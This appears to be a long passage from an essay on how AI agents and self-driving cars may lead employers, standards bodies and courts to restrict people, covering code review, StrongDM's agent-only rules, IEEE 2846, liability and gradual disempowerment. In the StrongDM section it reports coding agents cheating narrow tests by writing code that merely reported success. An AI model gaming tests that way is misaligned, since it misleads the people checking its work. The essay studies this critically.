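The reviews that remain may also be getting worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. They connect it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice the more a system does by itself, so they are least prepared when it needs them. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important moments, and employers to rotate supervisors and keep their skills up. Those remedies require the agent and the employer to adapt, and they slow the work somewhat.

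Scientists report a similar backlog. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, a Google-led study. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and reported a growing number of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to check AI's output. Laboratories could deal with the backlog by hiring more people to run experiments or by limiting which ideas get tested, and only the second would restrict anyone.

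### Restricting people or replacing them

StrongDM, an American security software company, went further than the company He and colleagues studied. Justin McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, published the rules of its AI team in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. They forbid people to write or review code. Willison (2026), a programmer who had seen a demonstration, compared the team to a "dark factory", a plant that needs no lights because only robots work there.

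At first, when the agents had to pass a narrow test, they sometimes cheated by writing code that simply reported success. McCarthy's team replaced many of its tests with "scenarios", descriptions of what a user might do, and often kept them outside the code so that the agents couldn't rewrite them. A language model judges how often the software would satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs, and can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them. It replaced human review with an environment it controlled, and the people who use Slack didn't have to change anything.

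StrongDM's rules mostly replace people instead of restricting them. Replacing people means giving their work to a machine, whereas restricted people are still involved but are allowed to do less, so that the machine doesn't struggle or slow down. An engineer who used to write code and now writes scenarios has a different job, which may be better or worse.

The ban on people writing code is not much of a restriction by this standard. StrongDM began its ban as an experiment to find out how far agents could get alone. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI adopted a similar ban so that its engineers would build whatever the agents lacked instead of doing the work themselves. Agents at other companies work with code written by people all the time, so neither team needed the ban to help its agents cope.

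The ban on reviewing code comes closer, because speed seems to be part of the reason for it. Lopopolo, whose team at OpenAI made human review optional, explains that agents produce far more than people can attend to, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." But a team could choose to run its agents more slowly and let people check the work. The limit therefore counts as the machine's, as it does with a train whose speed somebody could have set lower.

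Customers may have more to lose from this rule than the engineers do. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) criticises a team that builds security infrastructure for treating human review as an obstacle instead of a safeguard. It also warns that existing regulation isn't ready for software that no person has written or read. If a flaw let an intruder into a customer's systems, no programmer would have written or approved the faulty code.

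These two small teams set out to be extreme, so they are weak evidence about ordinary employers. The company with 802 developers had no such ban, and people there still reviewed about two-thirds of the changes. Some employers do pressure staff to use AI. He and colleagues mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. That is a harsh way to make people use a machine, but it doesn't require them to become more predictable for it.

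### Writing things down for agents

Lopopolo's team found that its agents couldn't use information kept outside the code repository, such as in a chat thread or somebody's memory. Similarly, a drone that relies on transmitter signals can't detect a glider without a transmitter. The engineers therefore had to record their plans, decisions and even matters of taste in the repository.

They also made the code more regular. Each part of the program may depend on other parts only in a fixed order, and automatic checks enforce this along with naming rules and limits on file size. "Agents are most effective in environments with strict boundaries and predictable structure," Lopopolo writes. So in 2026 an AI company was recommending environmental control for its own agents. But the rules applied to code that agents wrote, and people only had to write down what they wanted. Lopopolo concedes that such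 rules might feel pedantic to human programmers, who would have to follow them too if they shared the work with agents.

The study of 802 developers also suggests that agents work better in tidy codebases. After adopting AI, developers submitted 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Companies still have good reason to tidy old code for agents, and doing so restricts staff only if they lose ways of working that depended on the old system.

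A record made for an agent often helps new colleagues as well. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recommends making scientific datasets "agent-ready", which would presumably make them easier for other researchers to use too. The risk is that organisations will neglect knowledge people can't write down. Autor's paper takes its title from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that we know more than we can tell. An account manager may sense that a client is about to leave without being able to say why. If the company acts only on what its agents can read, her judgement loses influence even though no rule forbids it. Over time, staff may come to value only what goes into the record, which would be reverse adaptation in Winner's sense.

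Companies can avoid this by deciding where unwritten judgement should count. *Harness Engineering*, a reply to Lopopolo on the software consultant Martin Fowler's website, accepts the need for guides and automatic checks but recommends using them to direct people "to where our input is most important". OpenAI's agents already ask a person when a task requires judgement. Asking works only if the agent recognises when it needs help, which is hardest in the unusual cases where help matters most.

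### Shops, websites and the telephone

Companies are building separate ways for AI agents to shop, even though an agent that can use an ordinary website doesn't need them. In September 2025 OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets an agent place and pay for an order without working through a checkout page made for people. The protocol adds to the existing ways to shop, so it would restrict people only if shops closed their ordinary pages or charged more to use them. Shops have little reason to do that while most customers still browse for themselves.

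The danger is greater for services that few people use. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a telephone line that takes 500,000 calls, or $2 a call. If 90% of the callers switch to agents that deal directly with the company's computers, and the company can cut the cost of the line only by half, each remaining call costs $10. Managers would be tempted to close the line, which would affect people who can't or won't use an agent.

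Denmark's postal company, PostNord, stopped delivering letters at the end of 2025, after letter volume had fallen by more than 90% since 2000. Digital mail caused the decline, not AI agents, and another company took over the deliveries. But the case shows that a service can close because most of its users have left, even if nobody wants to restrict those who remain.

Agents could also have the opposite effect. A company can keep a telephone line open much more cheaply if an AI system answers it, and an agent can make a call or fill in a form for someone who finds that difficult. Companies could then keep the old ways of reaching them alongside the new ones, because translating between them would cost almost nothing.

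### Companies that restrict the agents

AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google uses agents as heavily as almost anyone, so this is good evidence that a company can use capable agents without giving up human review.

Google's practice could still change. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. As AI does more of that work, people will have more code to check, and Google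 could let some of it skip human review, as the company with 802 developers did.

Companies can also write rules for the agents themselves. Suppose a company required its agents to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if the only alternative was to work around the rules. An agent whose user objected halfway through a job would then have to stop, regardless of the consequences of the delay.

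Such rules may not survive competition. A company that makes its agents wait for people will be slower than one that doesn't, and customers may not see what they gain from the delay. The slower company can keep the rule if its rivals have to follow it too, or if customers learn from failures to value it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Replacing people with AI could matter more in the long run than restricting their behaviour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create things. As AI takes over these roles, organisations that insist on human involvement fall behind those that don't.

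The less these organisations need people, the less reason they have to look after them. Each change can also reinforce others. For example, companies that earn their money from AI can use that money to influence laws, which may then favour more AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually be unable to reverse the process.

This argument complicates any attempt to measure restrictions. A company that no longer depends on its employees doesn't need to make them predictable, just as a dark factory, which has no workers, doesn't need safety fences. People could therefore face fewer rules made for the sake of machines while also losing influence.

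Critics reply that influence doesn't have to come from work. Most pensioners don't work, yet politicians court them because they vote, and shareholders control companies without working at them. People with capable AI advisers could notice that they were losing influence and act together to stop it. On this view, the serious dangers are AI systems that pursue goals their users don't share and small groups of people who use AI to take power, and a gradual loss of control without either is unlikely.

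The booking agents in Trivedi and colleagues' example are a partial answer to the critics. Each agent serves its own user faithfully, but together they spoil the evening for everyone. Good personal advisers might fail in the same way unless people could also agree on common rules. Governments that live on oil revenue provide mixed evidence on whether citizens keep their influence when the state doesn't need their taxes. Many of these governments are not very accountable to their citizens, but Norway's is, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. People may therefore be able to keep influence they no longer earn through work if they secured it beforehand.

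The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible, and the fall in the share of code that people review is a small example of human involvement shrinking as agents produce more. But that company's managers could reverse the fall by hiring reviewers or slowing the agents down. The claim that all of humanity could lose control irreversibly depends on many such changes reinforcing one another, and there is much less evidence that they would.

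### Observations that would settle it

The two predictions differ on what should happen as agents improve and spread over the next few years.

| What to watch | If agents learn to cope with people | If agents lead to more restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' rules after an agent improves | Staff can abandon fixed forms and scripts | Employers keep the forms and scripts, or add more |
| Older, untidy code | Agents help about as much there as in new code | Agents still do better in new code, and staff must follow conventions made for them |
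| Code review | Reviewers get more time and better tools | Employers forbid reviews or penalise staff who delay a change |
| Telephone lines, paper forms and ordinary websites | They stay open at no extra charge | They close or cost more to use |
| Responses to an agent's failures | The operator repairs the agent or slows it down | The operator tells people to behave differently |

Researchers could follow people who stay in the same job while the agents around them improve, and record what those people are no longer allowed to do. This would be more useful than employment figures, because a company can replace half its staff without restricting the rest. The company with 802 developers already has records from before most of them used AI. Extending those records beyond April 2026 would show whether people's comments on code keep getting rarer. Interviews with the reviewers could show whether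 they chose to comment less or their managers stopped giving them time.

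## How do limits on people get written into standards, trials and liability rules?

The model traffic ordinance of the 1920s applied in a city only if the council voted for it, so people who wanted to cross mid-block could at least attend the meeting. Engineers can agree on a technical standard, an agency can extend a trial, and a jury can decide how careless an injured pedestrian was, all without a public vote. Any of these decisions can shift the duty to adapt onto people, even if nobody involved intends it.

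### What a car may assume about a pedestrian

In April 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2846, a standard that gives developers of self-driving cars a minimum set of assumptions to consider about other road users. It covers common situations, such as driving past a cyclist or approaching a junction where a building hides other traffic. For each, it lists the movements that need an assumed limit, such as a pedestrian's top speed or how hard the car ahead might brake, but developers choose the numbers.

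The limits must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". That definition protects pedestrians fairly well. The situations covered include people crossing against the signal, so Uber's software before the Tempe crash, which made no allowance for jaywalkers, would probably not have met the standard.

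Choosing the numbers is harder. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) bases its limits on almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany, setting each one at the most extreme movement recorded in that situation. The fastest pedestrian crossing the road without a crosswalk moved at 8.24 metres per second, a sprint. Pedestrians walking alongside a car never moved sideways faster than 0.22 metres per second.

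Suppose somebody is standing 1.5 metres from the path of a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The table shows how fast the car can go and still be sure of either stopping in time or passing before the person reaches its path. The middle row uses an average speed for jaywalkers from IEEE's review of earlier research.

| Fastest the pedestrian is assumed to move | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed for the car |
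|---|---|---|
| 0.22 m/s | 6.8 s | Any ordinary speed |
| 1.8 m/s | 0.83 s | 17 km/h |
| 8.24 m/s | 0.18 s | None |

A car that allowed for a sprint from every bystander could never pass anybody, which is the freezing robot problem again. With the lowest number, it could pass a crowded pavement at full speed. That number is low partly because Certad and colleagues, when sorting the video, counted people as alongside the car only if their paths did not cross the car's, so anyone who stepped into the road went into another category. A developer who used the number would need software that detected the change of category almost instantly.

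The same video is a poor guide to braking. No vehicle in it braked harder than about 2 metres per second squared in front of another, presumably because nobody had to make an emergency stop. Suppose a car following at 50 kilometres an hour takes half a second to respond, accelerating at 3 metres per second squared meanwhile, and then brakes at 4. If it assumed that the vehicle ahead would brake no harder than 2, the safe-distance formula would allow it to leave no gap. According to IEEE, German rules let a car assume a limit of 10 metres per second squared, which makes the required gap 27 metres.

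As with the safe-distance formula, behaviour beyond the chosen limit falls outside the safety guarantee. Under Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' rules, a car that doesn't respond as required is responsible for the accident. The other car must still brake or swerve if it can do so without causing another crash. But it need not have slowed down beforehand in case someone went beyond the chosen limit, and by then braking or swerving may be too late to help. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, the standard does not guarantee safety in all scenarios or address errors in perceiving or predicting people.

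IEEE's list of the organisations behind the standard includes carmakers, ride services, suppliers, universities and governments, but no groups that represent pedestrians or cyclists. Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye, chaired the working group until 2022. Francesca Favaro of Waymo then became acting chair, with Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary, according to a status update from IEEE (2022). They knew the subject far better than most outsiders, but their employers had an interest in limits that let cars move briskly.

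IEEE's procedures let people outside the group comment on drafts, but those people have to know a draft exists. The last round of voting, in January 2022, took ten days and involved only IEEE's ballot group. IEEE wanted the standard to be "open, transparent", but pedestrians have to buy a copy to read it.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain support the rules. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, regulators will rely more on the manufacturer's own safety case, safety management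 and reports after launch than on pass-or-fail tests.

The forum's 2021 regulation on automated lane-keeping prohibits collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The 2026 rules use similar words, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains how a manufacturer can use statistics on how often a situation occurs to show whether it is foreseeable, and a comparison with a competent human driver to show whether the collision was preventable.

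Defining foreseeable behaviour by its frequency could gradually restrict people. Suppose a manufacturer counts a behaviour as foreseeable if it happens at least once per million kilometres, and people cross a certain kind of road mid-block five times per million. If fear of traffic cuts that rate to 0.5, the manufacturer no longer has to show that its cars can cope with people crossing there, so crossing becomes more dangerous and fewer people try. Op den Camp and de Gelder would also draw scenarios from accident records, which helps because rare but deadly behaviour should still appear there.

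Comparing automated vehicles with a human driver can also excuse crashes they could have avoided. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes how the 2021 regulation uses driver models to separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones in three kinds of motorway event. In one model, the driver takes 1.15 seconds to notice a risk and react, then brakes at about 7.6 metres per second squared. From 60 kilometres an hour, that driver needs at least 37 metres to stop. A computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs about 23. If the car ahead swerves to reveal a stationary car 30 metres away, the model classifies the crash as unpreventable, though the computer could have avoided it.

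A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows another weakness of the comparison. A Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. Federal safety investigators also wanted to know whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time, which a model of reactions doesn't cover.

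The UN rules leave much of this to guidance. A proposed note in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, without favouring any one method. The British government proposed another note, on the rule that automated cars must not unreasonably disrupt traffic. Under this note, others may still have to adjust their speed, for example when an automated car joins a main road (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). This is reasonable, since human drivers expect the same courtesy, but it also means that officials settle part of the duty to adapt in a note few people will read.

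In Geneva, an outside organisation called Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. A later proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would require a manufacturer's safety case to allow for the unpredictability of both children and animals, since neither can be expected to respond predictably to traffic rules. This is the clearest attempt in these documents to make the car adapt to unpredictable people.

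### Trials that become permanent

Regulators approve a self-driving system for its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to run, such as particular roads, speeds, hours and weather. European rules require the system to handle all reasonably foreseeable traffic situations within that domain, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026). The domain restricts the machine, which must stay out of places it can't handle. A company can enlarge the domain by improving its cars, but a city can also change a place so that the cars can handle it.

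In 1999, three driverless shuttles began a pilot service at Rivium, a business park near Rotterdam, on a lane built for them that other people could cross only at set points. The operator replaced and extended the service in the mid-2000s, and the lane stayed reserved. This restricted people very little, because a short lane in a business park is much like a tram track. But by the end of a pilot like this, somebody has paid for the lane and passengers depend on the shuttles, so there has to be a stronger reason to end the service than there was to begin it.

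A robotaxi trial in San Francisco expanded in steps before it was reversed. In 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to carry passengers without a driver between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy fog or rain. In August 2023 another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, let the company charge for rides at any hour. The commissioners voted three to one, after hours of public comment and over city officials' objections. The fire department had complained about robotaxis blocking its crews, and protesters had been disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

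In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. During the trial, the state had let the cars run in more conditions but had not closed streets or restricted pedestrians, so it only had to suspend the permits to stop driverless operation.

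### Who pays after a crash

Under comparative fault, a court divides the blame for an accident into percentages and reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's own share. A pedestrian with losses of $1 million who was 30% to blame receives $700,000. In California, a pedestrian who was 60% to blame would still receive $400,000, but in Texas anyone more than half to blame gets nothing.

Juries decide what a reasonable person would have done, so the share of blame they assign to an injured person can change without any change in the law. Suppose a jury today gives a mid-block jaywalker 20% of the blame. If most cars eventually rely on people to use crosswalks, an operator's lawyer could argue that everybody knows this, and juries might come to assign 50%. The operator's share of $1 million in damages would then fall from $800,000 to $500,000. A software improvement that costs $25 million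 and prevents 40 such injuries would save the operator $32 million at the old percentage but only $20 million at the new one, so it would no longer pay for itself.

The change could also favour pedestrians. If everyone knows the cars stop, stepping out in front of one is less careless, and an operator whose car failed to stop would find it harder to blame a pedestrian who relied on it stopping.

British courts have changed their idea of reasonable conduct before Parliament changed the law. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the Court of Appeal decided that people injured without a seat belt on should generally lose 25% of their compensation if the belt would have prevented the injury altogether. Cars had belts by then, but Parliament did not make drivers wear them until 1983. The case shows how a court can turn the use of new equipment into a duty, though it isn't an example of restricting people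 for a machine's sake, because a belt protects its wearer however well the car drives.

The official advice in Britain's Highway Code could have a similar effect. Tennant and colleagues explain that ignoring this advice is not an offence, but is likely to count as evidence against someone in court. Ministers can revise the Code without a vote in Parliament, unless either House objects within 40 days. If they added a line advising pedestrians to carry a transmitter, those without one could receive less compensation.

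Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself in Great Britain, so victims don't have to prove that a driver was careless. The insurer can still reduce the payment if the victim was partly at fault, as in any other claim.

In Germany the keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries it causes, whether or not the keeper was careless. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a €10 million ceiling for damage caused by defects in an automated driving system. It also reports that German law requires a data recorder that logs malfunctions and shows when the system was driving, which should help victims prove their case. Since 2002, children under ten have generally borne no share of the blame for accidents with motor vehicles, unless they acted deliberately. An operator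 therefore can't reduce a nine-year-old's compensation because she ran after a ball, even if other pedestrians have become more predictable.

Courts have said little about pedestrians and fully self-driving cars because companies tend to settle. Uber settled within two weeks with the family of the woman killed in Tempe. A motorcyclist who collided with a Cruise test car in San Francisco in 2017 sued General Motors, which settled the following year, although the police report had blamed him. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its car dragged. She had apparently been crossing against the signal, but the terms are private, so outsiders can't tell whether that reduced the payment.

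The closest thing to a decided case involves Tesla's Autopilot, which assists a driver rather than replacing one. In 2019 a Tesla using it ran off the end of a road in Florida and hit a couple standing beside a parked car, killing the woman and seriously injuring the man. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The jury assigned no blame to the victims, so the verdict is not evidence that juries are becoming harder on people hit by such cars.

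### How strong is the evidence?

There is good evidence that standards and court decisions could shift the duty to adapt onto people without a vote, but little evidence that they have done so for self-driving cars. Nobody appears to have documented a court reducing a pedestrian's compensation for behaving in a way an automated car did not assume. In *Froom v Butcher* a court clearly changed what counts as reasonable, and in Rivium a trial lane became permanent, but neither took a street away from pedestrians.

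The lack of evidence is less reassuring for standards than for trials, because people can see a closed street but not the speed that a car's software assumes for a bystander. If a developer lowered that speed, its cars would pass people faster, and pedestrians might notice only that the street felt less safe.

People have mostly objected where they could see the change or comment on it officially. San Franciscans could see the robotaxis, and the commission had to hear them before it voted. Pilots sent thousands of comments on the FAA's right-of-way proposal, which the agency had to publish for comment. When the European Commission asked for feedback on its draft rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objected that the tests dealt mainly with other vehicles, although the rules also covered cities. By contrast, people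 can find out what a particular robotaxi assumes about a child on the pavement only if the company chooses to tell them.

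## When is it right to restrict people so that machines can work?

A restriction can be good or bad whether or not anyone voted for it. *When human beings are like drunk robots* (Sparrow and Howard, 2017) argues that once cars can drive themselves more safely than people can, it should be illegal for people to drive.

### The argument against human drivers

The philosophers Sparrow and Howard argue that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to endanger others who haven't agreed to it. Every driver endangers others, and the public accepts this because people need to get around. The public is much less willing to accept unnecessary danger, which is why laws against drunk driving are popular. Once a car can make the same journey more safely by itself, human drivers add unnecessary danger and become, in their words, "the moral equivalent of drunk robots".

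The principle also restricts the companies that make driverless cars, since Sparrow and Howard think it is unethical to sell such cars until they are safer than human drivers. They later attached the paper to a Monash University (2018) submission to Australia's National Transport Commission, which had left ethics out of a consultation on automated vehicles.

A government could forbid manufacturers to sell new cars that a person can drive, or forbid people to drive a car on public roads if it can drive itself. Sparrow and Howard expect the courts to push in the same direction. Someone hurt in a crash could sue a driver for switching off a safer system, or sue the manufacturer for making that possible. They don't expect any government to take away people's cars.

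In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) similarly argue for banning the production, sale and purchase of new standard cars if certain conditions hold, and they compare this to compulsory vaccination. The comparison is fair in that both protect other people. But a vaccination takes a few minutes and is often free, whereas a new car is one of the most expensive things most households buy.

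A driving ban of this kind is mostly an ordinary safety rule, because the case for it gets stronger as the machines improve. But Sparrow and Howard also give a reason that comes from the machines' limits. Driverless cars have trouble predicting human drivers, and those drivers may learn to cut in front of cars that always give way, so driverless cars would be safer still if they shared the road only with each other.

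### Safer than which drivers?

A small share of drivers, mostly young or reckless, cause most road deaths. A driverless car can therefore be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers, as Sparrow and Howard recognise.

Suppose a town has 10,000 drivers and 100 serious crashes a year. The 1,000 most reckless drivers cause 55, and the other 9,000 cause 45. The table compares mediocre driverless cars, which have 8 crashes a year per 1,000 cars, with good ones, which have 2.

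| Who switches to driverless cars | Crashes a year, mediocre car | Crashes a year, good car |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| The reckless drivers only | 53 | 47 |
| Everybody | 80 | 20 |

With the mediocre car, banning all human driving would prevent 20 crashes, but barring only the reckless drivers would prevent 47. With the good car, the full ban would do much better.

Sparrow and Howard reply that engineers would soon close the gap between a car that beats the average driver and one that beats the best. They also think governments should judge transport policy by the total harm it prevents. The first reply has held up well, since Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes is close to the good car's, at least on the streets where it operates. The second reply supports a full ban only when the cars are good. With mediocre cars, the town would prevent more harm by barring only the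 reckless drivers, if it could identify them before they crashed.

### What a ban would cost

Many people enjoy driving. That seems a weak reason to let others die, and enthusiasts could still drive on private tracks. But governments already let people endanger others for convenience, and Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that lower speed limits would save lives. If getting home five minutes sooner justifies some danger to others, the pleasure of driving might also justify a little.

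They discuss the objection that the public has never demanded speed limiters, and reply that a limiter takes something away from drivers, while a driverless car frees them from a chore. This difference may well predict how people would vote, but it doesn't show that unnecessary speed is more acceptable than unnecessary driving. A government that applied the principle consistently would have to slow the driverless cars down as well.

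A ban could also be unfair to people with little money. Sparrow and Howard expect driving to eventually cost more than being driven, partly because insurers will charge less to people who give up driving. Rich enthusiasts could then keep driving, while someone who depends on an old car in a village without robotaxis might have no affordable way to get to work. If only driverless cars were sold from a certain date, old cars would remain in use for a decade or more, which would postpone this problem but not solve it.

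Many people can't drive now, including children and some elderly and disabled people. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that driverless cars could increase total distance travelled by up to 14% because people without licences, elderly people and disabled people would travel more. This is a large benefit, but these people would get most of it even if other people kept driving.

Governments could also get much of the safety gain without a ban. Philosophers who study mixed traffic, in which people and machines drive on the same roads, have proposed fitting ordinary cars with speed limiters and alcohol locks. These would make people drive a little more like robots, but nobody has a legal right to speed or drive drunk. Suppose such devices halved the town's crashes to 50 a year. Switching to the good driverless car would then prevent 30 crashes a year instead of 80.

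If nine in ten people also switched voluntarily, the driverless cars would have 18 crashes a year and the remaining 1,000 drivers about 5. Banning those drivers would prevent only three crashes a year. It would prevent about 25 if the people who refused to switch were the reckless ones, but the town could then bar just the reckless drivers. The case for a full ban is therefore strongest if people are slow to switch, but a ban would also be hardest to pass in that situation.

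Leaving people at the wheel has drawbacks too. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) notes that every strategy proposed for coordinating human drivers with automated vehicles harms some human value, such as safety, democracy or accountability.

The argument against human drivers does not justify restricting pedestrians. A person on foot rarely endangers anyone else, so the principle that people shouldn't impose unnecessary danger on others mostly protects pedestrians from cars. Sparrow and Howard admit that people will step out in front of cars that always stop, and that this is a problem. But they find it hard to see how a society could justify deciding that people who cross outside official crossings should expect to be hit.

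### Rules that make everyone freer

Some restrictions give people more freedom than they take away. If drivers could choose which side of the road to use, everyone would have to drive slowly and watch for oncoming cars. A rule that everyone must keep right removes a choice that hardly anyone values and lets everyone travel faster. The rule also helps self-driving cars, but that is no reason to object to it.

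Keeping right works so well because the people who follow the rule also benefit from it. The Los Angeles ordinance of 1925, which banned jaywalking, also made traffic more orderly, but it mainly restricted pedestrians so that motorists could go faster. Anyone who calls a new restriction "just a rule of the road" should be able to show that it mostly benefits the people it restricts.

### Is unpredictability worth protecting?

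Several writers think people lose something important when institutions make them easier for machines to handle. They give different reasons, and few of them defend unpredictability for its own sake.

Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, argues that the law should protect what she calls the incomputable self. She means that a computer can describe the same person in many ways, and that people exercise their freedom partly by moving between these descriptions and disputing them. She is not claiming that people have a hidden core that computers can't reach. For example, a lender's program might treat a woman's frequent job changes as a sign of unreliability, while a recruiter's program treats them as a sign of ambition. If every institution used the lender's description, she could not escape it, and she might even become unreliable as a result.

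Hildebrandt also uses the computer scientist Philip Agre's idea of "capture". Computers can use only what somebody has turned into data, so organisations rearrange people's activities to produce the data. One example is the Danish law that makes vehicle owners liable for camera fines.

She wants the people whom a machine-learning system affects to help design it and to have effective rights to contest its decisions, but she does not reject machine learning itself. Most of her argument therefore defends the power to object. She comes closer to defending unpredictability itself when she draws on Hannah Arendt's concept of natality, the human capacity to begin something new. But somebody who chooses a route by tossing a coin is unpredictable without beginning anything, so the valuable thing is the ability to act for reasons that nobody foresaw.

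Frischmann and Selinger (2018), in *Re-Engineering Humanity*, fear that technology is training people to behave like simple machines. One of their examples is the online contract, which people accept by clicking "I agree" without reading it. An earlier article, *Thoughts on techno-social engineering of humans and the freedom to be off* (2016), describes such contracts as nudging people to become predictable and ultimately programmable. Frischmann and Selinger also mention a call-centre receptionist who followed her script so closely that a caller took her for a machine.

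One proposed test has two steps. The first is to ask whether people in a given setting behave so much like simple machines that a machine could replace them without significant loss. If so, a warning "yellow light" comes on, and the second step is to judge whether the arrangement harms them. A crowd waiting at a red traffic light might well trigger this warning, but most people would approve of the arrangement. Predictable behavior is therefore a reason to look more closely, but harm has to be shown separately.

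Frischmann and Selinger worry most about how small changes add up. Each change can make sense for the person who accepts it, just as it makes sense for each herder to add one more sheep to a common pasture, even though together the sheep eat all the grass. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, they imagine the end point as a planet-wide system that keeps everybody as happy as possible at the lowest cost, partly by shaping what people want. When they described it to the philosopher Peter Singer, he replied that if it really made all sentient beings as happy as possible for ever, that would matter more than democracy.

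Singer's reply is a serious objection to Frischmann and Selinger's view, but it provides little support for ordinary restrictions, which offer nobody perfect happiness in return. They object that such a system would impose one idea of the good life on everybody, including future generations. They want people to have a "freedom to be off", which means being able to live and develop without constant steering by technology. They are defending the power to refuse, which a person could use to lead a thoroughly predictable life.

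The political scientist James Scott makes a more practical case in *Two Cheers for Anarchism* (2012), arguing that formal systems depend on people who don't follow them exactly. His evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers protest by obeying every rule. Paris taxi drivers have brought the city's traffic to a standstill by following all the traffic regulations. Workers at Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, went back to the engineers' official procedures, which they knew were slower than the methods they had worked out themselves.

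EconLog's *KevinDC on Jakarta Local Knowledge Rules and Marines* connects Scott's argument to software. Algorithms appear to direct food delivery drivers in Indonesia, but the drivers correct faulty GPS locations and know which roads have the most potholes and which traffic lights stay red longest. If a company made its drivers follow the app exactly, its service would get worse.

This is a good argument against restricting workers whose improvisation keeps a system going, but it weakens as machines learn what the workers know. Improvisation can also be dangerous, as it was for the two Australian mine workers who went to move the stopped driverless trucks by hand.

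Scott also thinks people need practice in judging rules. In 1990 he spent several evenings outside a railway station in Neubrandenburg, in eastern Germany, where 50 or 60 pedestrians would wait up to five minutes for a green light with no car in sight. The few who crossed on red were scolded. Scott recommends "anarchist calisthenics", which means breaking a trivial, senseless law every day or so to be ready when a serious one has to be broken. He has no evidence that jaywalkers are better at resisting tyrants. A Dutch scholar once stopped him from crossing an empty street because it would set a bad example for children, and he now checks that no children are watching before he jaywalks.

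Scott could at least choose to cross. *The Place of Human Beings in the Infosphere* (Corriero, 2021) draws on an older distinction between an open world, in which people can act freely, and an environment, to which they can only react. Unlike a fence, a law against crossing leaves people in the open world, because someone who sees an injured child on the other side can still run across and explain later. Restrictions that people physically can't break therefore need a better justification than laws, especially where somebody might have a good reason to break them.

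People can follow many rules that make them more predictable and still be able to refuse, make mistakes and object. A surgeon who washes her hands the same way every time has lost nothing important. Children's play is one of the few cases in which unpredictability seems valuable in itself, since a game with every move fixed in advance would hardly be play. The children who left American streets in the 1920s lost some of their freedom to play unpredictably, as well as the space.

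### People who cannot comply

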